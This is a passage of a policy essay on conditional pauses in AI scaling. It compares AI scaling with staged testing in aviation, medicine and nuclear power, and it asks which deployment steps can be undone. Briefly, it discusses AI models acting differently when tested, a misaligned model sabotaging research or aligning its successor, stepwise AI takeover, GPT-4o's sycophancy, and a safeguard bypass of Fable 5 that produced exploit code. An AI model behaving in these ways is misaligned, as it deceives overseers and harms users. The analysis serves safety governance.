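Without the fifth premise, waiting could bring gains but also allow a catastrophe. Shah suggested pausing once an AI agent passed ten or more of METR's tests for *autonomous replication*, the ability to acquire resources and make copies of itself. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for this ability, but in October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it may well have been right. But a very cautious trigger is likely to fire while models still seem harmless, which is when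 a developer will be most tempted to move it.

A critic in the debate wanted a fixed cutoff until regulators were ready, arguing that nobody could define an unacceptable level of danger and that treaties take years. Shah replied that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself such a definition, and that people could start pushing for a conditional rule immediately. The reply is fair, although a crude cutoff does avoid disputes over test results.

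### Research that continues during a pause

If a pause stops only large training runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms. At the normal pace in Davidson's example, a training run of a given size would have four times as much effective compute after a two-year pause. If research went three times as fast, it would have 64 times as much. The first model trained after the pause could then be a much bigger and riskier step than the one the developer postponed.

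Shah answered that conditional pauses would come later, when he expected progress to be slower, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR's broad definition of scaling supports a better reply, which is that the developer can measure the next step by capability and use less compute to take it. The developer can also pause its own algorithmic research, though it cannot stop research elsewhere. The pause is still useful if protections improve faster than the danger grows, but that is harder when AI is speeding up the research.

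### When a pause may end

A weak condition for resuming can make a pause ineffective. If the developer only has to announce that it has improved its safeguards, it can restart whenever it likes.

Anthropic's current policy shows how hard it is to write a strong condition. For models past the automated-research threshold, the company promises to delay in two situations and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. The first promise also lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a pause could end without any improvement in safety.

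Even the requirement for a "strong argument" leaves much to judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decision, but the company thinks third parties should ultimately judge such arguments for the whole industry. Karnofsky likewise expected if-then commitments to need outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

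A condition can also be too strong, as Carlsmith argued about demands for formal proof of safety. Karnofsky's red team is a workable compromise for the weapons example. It approves the safeguards only if it has tried to get dangerous advice from the model and failed. If it succeeds, the developer must withhold the model and fix the safeguards.

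## Stepwise testing in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

Test pilots, doctors and reactor operators have worked under if-then rules for decades. They take something dangerous a little further, measure what happens, and continue only if the result is good enough. When Anthropic announced its first scaling policy in 2023, it compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. People have also died in stepwise tests, and the reasons for those deaths are at least as useful for judging the comparison as the tests that succeeded.

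### How fast an aircraft can safely fly

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres it can safely handle. Engineers calculate it before the first flight. Test pilots then check it by *envelope expansion*, starting well inside the calculated limits and working outwards. NASA's X-59 is an experimental jet that should break the sound barrier with a thump instead of a boom. It made 15 flights at up to 95 percent of the speed of sound before its first supersonic attempt, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). It reached 1.4 times the speed of sound on 12 June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

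One reason to test aircraft in steps is *flutter*. Air flowing over a wing makes it bend and twist. Above a certain speed, the air can add energy to this vibration faster than it dissipates, and the wing may shake apart. Early aviators checked for flutter by flying at full speed. In 1935 a German engineer, von Schlippe, began deliberately shaking aircraft at gradually higher speeds and plotting how strongly they vibrated. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, recounts that this worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during its tests.

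Modern teams use the same idea with better instruments:

1. The pilot holds a steady speed.
2. A device on the aircraft, or a quick movement of the controls, sets the structure vibrating.
3. Engineers on the ground measure the *damping*, which is how quickly each vibration dies away.
4. They plot damping against speed and extend the trend to the next planned speed.
5. If the predicted damping is high enough, the test director clears the pilot to accelerate. Otherwise the test ends.

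In a hypothetical flight test, damping is 0.08 at 300 knots, 0.06 at 320 and 0.04 at 340. A straight line through these points predicts damping of 0.02 at 360 knots and zero at 380, where flutter would start. A team that required damping of at least 0.03 would stop at 340 knots, before any flutter occurred.

In tests of a KC-135 tanker with modified wingtips, two of the aircraft's vibrations began to reinforce each other as it flew faster, and their damping fell until the team judged it unsafe to continue. Kehoe thinks the warning was adequate mainly because the damping fell gradually. He calls extrapolating the damping trend to higher speeds "questionable", since real trends can curve and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. He also doubts that the methods of the time could catch a sudden change between two test points. Accelerating from one point to the next was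 the most dangerous part of the test, because engineers then had to rely on watching the raw signals and their own experience.

Engineers have two partial remedies. The FAA's *AC 25.629-1C*, guidance from the US aviation regulator to makers of large aircraft, advises them to look for a clear trend of damping against speed and, if they cannot find one, to fly enough extra test points to be confident that nothing is getting worse. Engineers can also use a method described in Tech Briefs, which starts with a cautious estimate of the flutter speed from a mathematical model and relies more on flight data as the aircraft approaches that speed.

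A test can also miss flutter by not shaking the aircraft hard enough. In one test in the 1950s, jabs of the rudder caused no trouble at one speed, but small rockets later set off flutter at 5 knots below it. The aircraft had already flown past its flutter speed unnoticed. AI evaluators similarly worry that tests may miss what a model can do if they give it too little time or too few tools.

Better protection can make it safe to go past the old limit. NASA flew its X-56A research aircraft beyond the flutter speed by using a control system that actively suppressed the vibration (Grauer, Reich et al., 2023). In the rule P − R(c) ≥ 0, the control system raised P.

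### Two warnings before the G650 crash

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a new business jet, crashed in Roswell, New Mexico, while its crew practised takeoffs with one engine idling. All four people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the crash to a wrong prediction that Gulfstream had two chances to correct.

A wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. Close to the ground, this happens at a shallower angle than higher up. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), Gulfstream expected the wing to stall at 13.1 degrees during a test takeoff and had set the cockpit warning to go off at 12.3. The right wing stalled at 11.2 degrees, before the pilots had any warning. The wingtip struck the runway, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned.

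The same wing had stalled in the same way twice before. In November 2010 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after leaving the ground. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and repeated the test immediately. In March 2011 it happened again. This time the pilots and the lead test engineer suspected a stall, but the recorded angle was 11.5 degrees and the engineer did not expect a stall below 13. He and a senior pilot therefore blamed a sideways slip, made worse because a stabilising system was switched off. They had relied on the predicted stall angle to dismiss evidence that it was wrong. The NTSB found that data from these two flights would have been enough to work out the true stall angle.

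Meanwhile, the warning had been going off during tests and spoiling them, so in March engineers made it less sensitive by raising its setting. This cut the gap between the warning and the expected stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The old setting of 11.6 degrees would also have been too high. An AI developer whose cautious trigger keeps firing on models that seem harmless will be similarly tempted to loosen it.

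The test's lead engineer had told the crew to abandon a takeoff if the nose rose to 11 degrees early on. But the limit was not in the written instructions, and people in the programme had different ideas about how long it applied. Nobody on the ground team was assigned to watch the angle and call a halt. After two runs that morning, one engineer on the ground pointed out that the nose had gone too high, but the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed the remark.

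The crew was also trying to meet an impossible target speed. Gulfstream had promised short takeoffs, so it wanted the aircraft to pass 35 feet at only 135 knots. The company later put the right figure at 150. When the aircraft kept exceeding the target, the team tried raising the nose sooner, which brought the wing closer to a stall. Data from earlier tests could have exposed the mistake, but the lead engineer had to plan and run the tests as well as analyse the results, and he did not finish a draft report on those data until about a week before the crash. Gulfstream had no checkpoint that required the team to wait for the report.

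The NTSB contrasted this with military practice. The manual of the US Naval Test Pilot School says that after an unexpected result "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". In the Air Force, an unusual event puts the affected tests on hold until the team has a plan of action, which is very close to a conditional pause. Gulfstream did not require a senior engineering review after such events, and its managers were pushing to certify the aircraft by the third quarter of 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) complained about the "overly aggressive schedule" two days before the crash, but it had little or no direct role in manufacturers' development flights.

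Gulfstream had investigated similar rolls in two earlier models more carefully than those in the G650, and its chief test pilot thought the FAA's participation in the earlier tests might explain the difference. The earlier events had also been harder to ignore, since one aircraft's wingtip had hit the runway and the other aircraft had landed hard. After the G650 crash, the company suspended such tests for the rest of the year. The G650 received certification in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

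### What a clean result in three patients is worth

New drugs are also tested in stages, but more slowly. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Each phase exposes more people, but by then researchers know more about the risks. Most drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

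In phase 1, researchers usually raise the dose in steps. A common rule for cancer drugs is *3+3*. Researchers give a dose to three patients and watch for side effects serious enough to limit the dose. If none of the three has one, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have such side effects, the dose is too high, and the researchers return to a lower one.

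If each patient has a chance p of a serious side effect, a dose passes with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxic reaction. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does. For a dose that is toxic to 30 percent of patients, the sum is 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 0.49, so such a dose passes about half the time.

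| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance that the dose passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% |

A rule that makes mistakes half the time can still be sensible when the next step will reveal the mistake and the patients can recover. The patients in these trials are usually seriously ill, doctors can treat many of the side effects, and the next dose gives the researchers another chance to notice the toxicity. If the next dose up were toxic to half of patients, the chance of wrongly passing both doses would be only about 8 percent. The same rule would be terrible for a step that might do permanent damage to everyone.

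A few good results prove little. If three patients have no side effects, that rules out only side-effect rates above 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 patients without side effects. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can run the same model thousands of times without hurting anyone. But the runs have to resemble what users will do, and nobody can list everything that millions of users will try.

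Later trials raise the different problem of when to stop early. An independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running, so that patients do not keep receiving a harmful drug, or a placebo when the drug clearly works. But each review is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If the committee tests for a benefit five times, accepting a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time, the overall chance rises to about 14 percent.

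Statisticians deal with this by fixing *stopping boundaries* in advance. Under Pocock's method with five looks, the committee stops only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 1.6 percent of the time. The O'Brien–Fleming method is far stricter early on, with a threshold of about 1 in 200,000 at the first look and about 4 percent at the last. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for success.

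AI developers would benefit from some of this discipline. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing a safety test, and the developer makes small changes and retests it each time it fails. If the changes do not make the model safer and the tests are independent, it has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

### Six volunteers in London

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Two others received a placebo. This was the drug's first trial in humans. Within about 90 minutes, all six men given the drug were having a violent immune reaction. Within a day they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. They all survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

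The dose had seemed extremely cautious because the men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and monkeys had tolerated 50, which is 500 times more. But the antibody worked by activating T cells, a type of immune cell, and later calculations suggested that even this dose would occupy around 90 percent of its targets on them. The monkeys were also a poor guide to how humans would react. In 2010 researchers reported that a group of T cells that reacts strongly to the drug in humans lacks the drug's target in that species of monkey.

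The staff also dosed the men about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms took 50 minutes or more to appear, so nobody could learn from the first man's reaction before treating the next few. If the staff had waited a day after the first dose, probably only one man would have become ill.

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which recommended changes that European regulators largely adopted in 2007. When setting the first dose of a high-risk drug, researchers should consider the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in humans, as well as the highest dose that did not harm animals. They should normally treat one person first and wait long enough to see any reaction before treating others. When a Russian company tested the same antibody some years later, it started at a thousandth of the London dose and raised it gradually. Its volunteers did not have the reaction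 seen in London.

These changes did not fix every weakness. In January 2016, volunteers in a trial in Rennes, France, were taking repeated doses of an experimental drug. Lower doses had caused no serious harm. One evening, a volunteer went to hospital, and the next morning the staff gave the others in his group another dose. The hospitalized volunteer died a week later, and several of the others had neurological injuries. European regulators revised their guidance again in 2017, paying more attention to repeated doses and rules for stopping.

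### Bringing a reactor to full power

A nuclear reactor has its own test programme, which begins before it contains any fuel. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, sets out what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers acceptable. (Plant owners may propose other methods, and NRC staff have since decided to revise the guide.)

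The reactor's owner first tests pumps, valves, alarms and emergency systems, then loads the fuel a little at a time. Before each addition, engineers predict how much closer it will bring the reactor to a self-sustaining chain reaction and decide what to do if the measurement differs from their prediction. A senior operator with no other duties supervises the loading. The operators then cautiously start the chain reaction, a stage known as *initial criticality*.

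Engineers next run *low-power physics tests*, normally at less than 5 percent of full power. They measure, for example, how strongly each group of control rods slows the reaction and how the reaction changes as the water warms up. They compare the results with the calculations behind the plant's safety analysis. Workers can also fix faults more easily at this stage, because a reactor that has produced little power contains few radioactive waste products.

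The operators then raise the power in stages, a process called *power ascension*. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, the NRC recommends *hold points* at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power. At each one, designated staff have to evaluate and approve the test results before the power goes higher. In some tests, the operators deliberately disturb the plant, for instance by tripping the turbine, to see whether it responds as predicted.

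Two of the guide's recommendations would be worth copying elsewhere. First, engineers should use realistic values to predict test results, even though the safety analysis uses pessimistic ones. If they compared the plant only with a pessimistic prediction, they could miss behaviour they did not understand because the plant still did better than predicted. Second, operators should not run tests outside the range of conditions covered by the safety analysis.

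The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 shows that going slowly or staying at a low level is only safe if someone understands how the system behaves there. The operators were preparing a test of the plant's electrical supply and planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat or more. The power fell much too low, and they went ahead at about 200 megawatts. That type of reactor was particularly unstable at low power.

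TVO, the owner of Olkiluoto 3, a large pressurised-water reactor in Finland, began the chain reaction in December 2021, after the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, had given permission. TVO expected regular production by the following summer. It connected the reactor to the grid in March 2022 at about 100 of the plant's 1,600 megawatts. In May, workers found loose material in a part of the turbine system that reheats steam, and stopped for repairs. The reactor reached full power on 30 September.

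A few weeks later, inspectors found cracks in the pumps that return water to the steam generators. TVO stopped again to investigate, although Finland badly wanted the electricity that winter because imports from Russia had ended. Regular production began in April 2023, sixteen months after the first chain reaction. For comparison, the NRC says plant owners have typically allowed at least three months for start-up tests. It also warns that unreasonably long testing can be a sign of poor operation or basic design problems.

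None of the faults at Olkiluoto caused a nuclear accident, and a working test programme should cause roughly these delays when it finds a fault. But the pump damage was found only after the reactor had passed every power level. Some faults take time to develop, so a plant can pass a hold point before they appear. A new AI model could likewise go through a month of use without incident and still develop problems later.

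### Six conditions, and how AI compares

These cases suggest that staging works well under six conditions:

1. A theory predicts what should happen at the next step.
2. Harm appears in a mild form before it becomes severe.
3. The testers can retreat after a bad result.
4. The thing they are testing does not react to being tested.
5. Any harm stays confined to a small group or place.
6. Someone independent can stop the programme.

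Even the established procedures do not always meet these conditions. The London volunteers could not undo the dose once the antibody was in their blood. Patients also react to being tested, so many trials do not tell them whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. AI scaling meets fewer of the conditions, and meets some of them only for certain kinds of harm.

Prediction is the largest gap between frontier AI and these fields. Developers can forecast some things very well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. It had also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems, but it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it can help make a weapon. Flutter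 engineers have equations that connect a wing's vibration to its breaking, but AI developers have nothing comparable to connect a model's training to the harm it might do.

Developers could still borrow the NRC's method. Before a training run, they could write down the range of scores they expect on each dangerous-capability test and treat any score outside it as a reason to stop and investigate, even if the score is below the capability threshold. All three times, the G650's wing stalled at a lower angle than Gulfstream expected. An AI model could similarly do something alarming while under every official limit.

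A general AI model also has no obvious equivalent of an aircraft's flight envelope. Heidy Khlaaf, a software safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that developers should define the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate, so that others can assess its risks under those conditions. This is good advice for an AI system that reads medical scans, but it is much harder to follow for a model that people use for all kinds of tasks, and companies would lose a lot of business by restricting such a model.

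Whether harm starts out mild probably depends on the kind of danger. People who use AI for fraud or hacking are likely to cause small losses before large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a serious warning for OpenAI. With a model that could help start a pandemic, there might be no such warning outside the laboratory, so developers would have to find partial abilities in their tests.

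Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the comparison fails altogether for AI that is much more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can only test and correct an AI while it is too weak to take over, so their methods have to work on the first AI that is strong enough to do so, with no second try if they fail. They also use nuclear reactors as an example of how hard it is to control a process that can run away within seconds, even with a good understanding of the physics.

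Part of this argument applies to every staged test. Slower flights could not test the X-59 at supersonic speed. Its first supersonic flight was still reasonable because engineers had a well-tested theory of supersonic flight and decades of experience with other aircraft. The argument is therefore strongest where theory is weak, as it is for AI. Smaller steps help if a slightly stronger model behaves much like the last one, but they help much less if gaining the ability to resist correction changes how the model behaves. Tests on weaker models cannot completely show whether this will happen.

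Being able to retreat is the condition for stepwise testing that AI meets best, as long as the developer has not published the model's weights. Stopping a model on the developer's own computers is in some ways easier than stopping a takeoff, because pilots have only seconds to decide.

Some AI models can recognise a test and might behave better because of it, a problem that does not arise when testing wings or antibodies. Drug trials address a similar problem by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the real drug. The equivalent for AI is a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. This is harder to arrange because the model may be good at detecting the difference, and may get better at it as the model is improved.

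Harm from AI is also harder to confine. The people on the G650 knew they were testing an aircraft, and the men in London had volunteered for a drug trial, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Reactors have thick containment buildings in case all other safeguards fail. An AI developer can improve its containment, but it also wants to give agents access to the internet and to real work, because that access makes them useful.

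Independence is mostly a matter of rules and money, so it may be the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed that regulators of the most capable AI models learn from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The proposal covers who must provide the evidence and who can refuse permission. It does not solve the scientific problem of what evidence would be convincing, and a regulator with weak tests could confidently approve a dangerous model.

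Other industries also show that independent oversight has to cover the stage at which the danger arises. STUK had to approve the start of the chain reaction at Olkiluoto, well before the plant went into regular production. NRC inspectors check start-up test procedures and whether plant staff evaluate the results properly. The FAA would have examined the G650 before customers could fly it, but the crew died earlier, in the company's own tests. An AI regulator that only examined products before release would likewise not cover training and internal use. METR has been able to examine Anthropic's internal data, but the company's own leaders still make the final decision, so their role is closer to that of Gulfstream's managers than to STUK's.

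## Which scaling steps can be undone

Turning a model off stops it from acting further, but does not undo its past actions or remove any copies, code or habits that other people have acquired from it. Whether staging keeps decisions reversible therefore depends on how much remains after a developer reverses a step.

### What a deleted model leaves behind

A developer can partly undo a training run by deleting the weights and writing off the money it spent, but any stolen copy will remain. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes US companies as far from secure against well-resourced states and warns that China could get superhuman AI right after a US company builds it. The developer's staff will also still know which methods worked, and any paper they have published will stay public. A developer that defers the run avoids both problems.

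Stopping internal use does not undo harm already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that has worked inside a company for months also leaves behind code, experimental results and training data. A developer that later finds the model was misaligned has to search all of this for sabotage that may look like ordinary work. The search is easier if the developer has recorded what the model produced and still employs people who can understand it.

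If the model helped build its successor, the developer may have to discard the successor too and go back to the last model it trusts. The AI Futures Project worries that a model could align the next one to itself. One of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, for example nine months from the end of training. Customers would then probably have used the model before it helped build another, which would give people time to discover its faults while the developer could still keep them out of the next generation.

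A developer cannot recall published weights, even if websites agree to stop hosting them. Any further protection has to come from the rest of society, such as software companies that fix the weaknesses the model can find.

### Four days of flattery

Companies have withdrawn several models that people used through an interface, so there is better evidence about this act than about the others.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear, even when that fed their anger or encouraged rash decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday, monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions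 the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT‑4o rollback was about as good as a reversal gets, because OpenAI still had the old version, the fault appeared within days, and people had had little time to get used to the new one. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Some of them presumably acted on bad advice that weekend, and restoring the old model didn't help them.

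### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI had much more trouble removing GPT-4o itself. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the model had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Users protested at once, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are good evidence of how the most determined users felt but reveal little about how many people agreed with them.

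OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which could be about 100,000 people according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The percentage probably understates the model's popularity, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

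The six months between OpenAI's two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o are a mild example of how users' attachment can keep a flawed model in service. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Wu records that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The company kept offering it for another three months. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that developers may keep models that users are attached to in service longer than is technically best, and that regulators have to act before attachment spreads. If a model with more serious faults were equally popular, its developer would face the same pressure to keep it.

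Some dependence on a model is also hard to see. GPT-4o stayed available to software developers after it left ChatGPT, and the remaining versions are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) explains how website owners can check whether their plugins still use GPT-4o or its smaller variants. An AI developer that withdraws a model at short notice can break products whose owners did not know they were using it.

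Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before the February retirement, some users tried to train their own versions of GPT-4o with the help of the original. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and companies do it on a much larger scale. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress in AI comes from distilling the best American models. A rival that has collected a model's answers keeps them when access ends.

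The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, describes one supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive. OpenAI could never undo that release, although the retirement that prompted the proposal is reversible. OpenAI also does not need to publish the weights to keep GPT-4o recoverable. Companies almost never delete the models they retire, according to Caswell's *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026), so OpenAI could probably bring it back if it wanted to.

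### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone.

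The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

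Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms this outcome and cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

A government can get a leading model switched off very quickly, even against its developer's wishes. It is less clear that a government could keep a model off for good. Fable 5 had been out for three days, Anthropic's other models were still available, and the danger seems to have been small. Even then, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove thought the risk of the government turning off its models could hinder the sale. Once investors have paid for shares based on expected revenue, they also lose money when a model is withdrawn.

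*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is much easier to meet before a general release, because the public has not yet built anything on the model.

A developer can make a withdrawal more useful by preparing for it. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If someone had obtained dangerous help during those three days, the company might have been able to find out and warn the likely victims.

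### When reversible steps add up

A developer might be able to undo each step soon after taking it and still be unable to get back to where it started.

A scaling step can be harder to undo once later steps build on it. OpenAI believes that several changes in its April 2025 update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It could remove them all at once because it had released them in a single update. If it had released one change a month, going back to a version without the problem would also have meant losing months of other improvements.

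Withdrawing a model also becomes harder with time. Users get attached, businesses redesign their work, and staff who used to do a job without AI leave or lose practice. Each day's delay may add only a little difficulty, so a developer that decides day by day may keep waiting until withdrawal has become too hard to carry out.

Finding faults late can have the same effect. Suppose a developer takes one step a month and can easily undo each step for three months, but a fault takes six months to appear. A fault in the first step would appear three months too late to undo that step easily, after the developer had taken five more. Taking a step every two months would put fewer later steps at risk, but it would still be too late to undo the first one easily. The developer would need to find faults sooner or keep the old arrangements running for longer.

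The most serious version of this problem concerns control over AI. The AI Futures Project expects that any AI takeover would involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early sign might be that a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centres, and a late one might be that a billion people are dead. The early signs are vaguer and may be harder to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time the late ones appear.

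A rule that covers only the latest step would miss all of these problems. Buhai's proposal to certify that a firm can roll back a release would be more useful if the certificate covered a longer period. For example, a developer could show that it could return to last year's models and working methods within a week. It would have to rehearse this occasionally, because people often don't notice what they depend on until it stops working.

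### Compute that builds up during a pause

A pause can also make the postponed step larger, because chip factories and data-centre builders keep working while a developer pauses training. New chips that the developer has no use for sit idle until the pause ends, then become available all at once. The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" because it could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement to slow down collapses.

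Chips and training data can also accumulate during a pause. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project considers would make companies spend all their compute on *inference*, which means running existing models, for outside customers. They could not train new models, but their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing ones, and the companies might stockpile training data. Together with better algorithms, the extra chips and data could make the first step after the pause even larger, and the developer would take that step after its longest period without a new model to practise testing on.

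The effect depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast the supply of chips grows. The AI Futures Project is less worried about the effect of a pause within the United States, which it thinks could last about a year, than about that of an international pause lasting many years. In an earlier scenario, it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this. A long pause might also partly offset the effect, since investors would have less reason to pay for data centres that nobody could use for training.

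For a pause within one country, the AI Futures Project prefers to put the chips to other uses. It suggests that companies could spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. This would keep revenue coming in and might make the next step safer. The risk of a sudden jump in capability would remain, because a company could move the same chips back to training when the rule ended, though it would have to disappoint its customers. Capping the capability of the first model trained after a pause would address that risk more directly.

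### What a costly retreat is worth

Staging can still be useful even though developers can rarely undo a step completely. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly (1996) studied a firm that can sell its equipment, but for less than it paid. Fully reversible and fully irreversible investments are the extremes of their model, and most real investments fall between them.

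A firm whose machines resell for less than they cost buys another when the revenue from one more rises to an upper limit, sells one when that revenue falls to a lower limit, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose a machine costs $100 and resells for $60, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A machine that will earn $8 a year forever is not worth buying, because $100 in the bank would earn $10. A firm that already owns the machine should keep it, because the $60 from selling it would earn only $6. Uncertainty about future revenue moves the two limits further apart. If machines resold for their full price, the limits would be the same, and if they resold for nothing, the firm would never sell.

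We can use the earlier example to calculate how much an AI developer gains from being able to partly undo a step. The step had a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 500. Waiting to learn which outcome would occur was worth 85.5. Suppose the developer can withdraw the model after a bad result, without loss to itself, and so prevent part of the damage.

| Share of the damage that withdrawal prevents | Act now | Advantage of waiting | Highest chance of disaster at which to act now |
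|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45.5 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 65 | 20.5 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 85 | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| All | 90 | −4.5 | Any |

Being able to prevent half the damage raises the value of acting now by 25, but the developer should still wait. This ability matters more to a developer that cannot wait, because it can make the step worth taking. With only an 80 percent chance of safety, the step is worth −20 if nobody can undo any of the damage and 30 if withdrawal prevents half of it.

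The last column also shows that a developer will accept more than four times as much risk as it should if it believes withdrawal would prevent 90 percent of the damage and the true figure is 50 percent. The true figure depends heavily on the kind of harm. Withdrawing a flattering chatbot after four days probably prevents most of the damage it would have done, but withdrawing a model after it has helped someone start a pandemic prevents almost none.

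Abel and Eberly's two triggers also help explain why a developer might keep offering a model that it would no longer choose to release. Some reluctance to withdraw a model is reasonable, since the people who rely on it suffer when it disappears. But much of the harm from keeping it available may fall on other people, so the developer will tend to withdraw models too late. It could reduce this problem by deciding before release, when it has no customers to lose, which findings would make it withdraw the model.

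## Whether warning signs appear and are noticed in time

A developer that has decided what would make it stop or withdraw a model still has to notice when that happens. In the worked example, waiting one period showed for certain whether the step was safe. Real tests can pass a dangerous model as safe (a *miss*) or flag a safe model as dangerous (a *false alarm*).

### How good a test has to be

Let m be the chance that a test misses a dangerous model, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm about a safe one. Assume that a false alarm ends the project for good. The step is safe with probability 0.9. A safe model passes with probability 1 − f and gains 100, which contributes 90(1 − f). The step is dangerous with probability 0.1. A dangerous model passes with probability m and loses 500, which takes away 50m. All this happens one period later, so waiting for the test is worth

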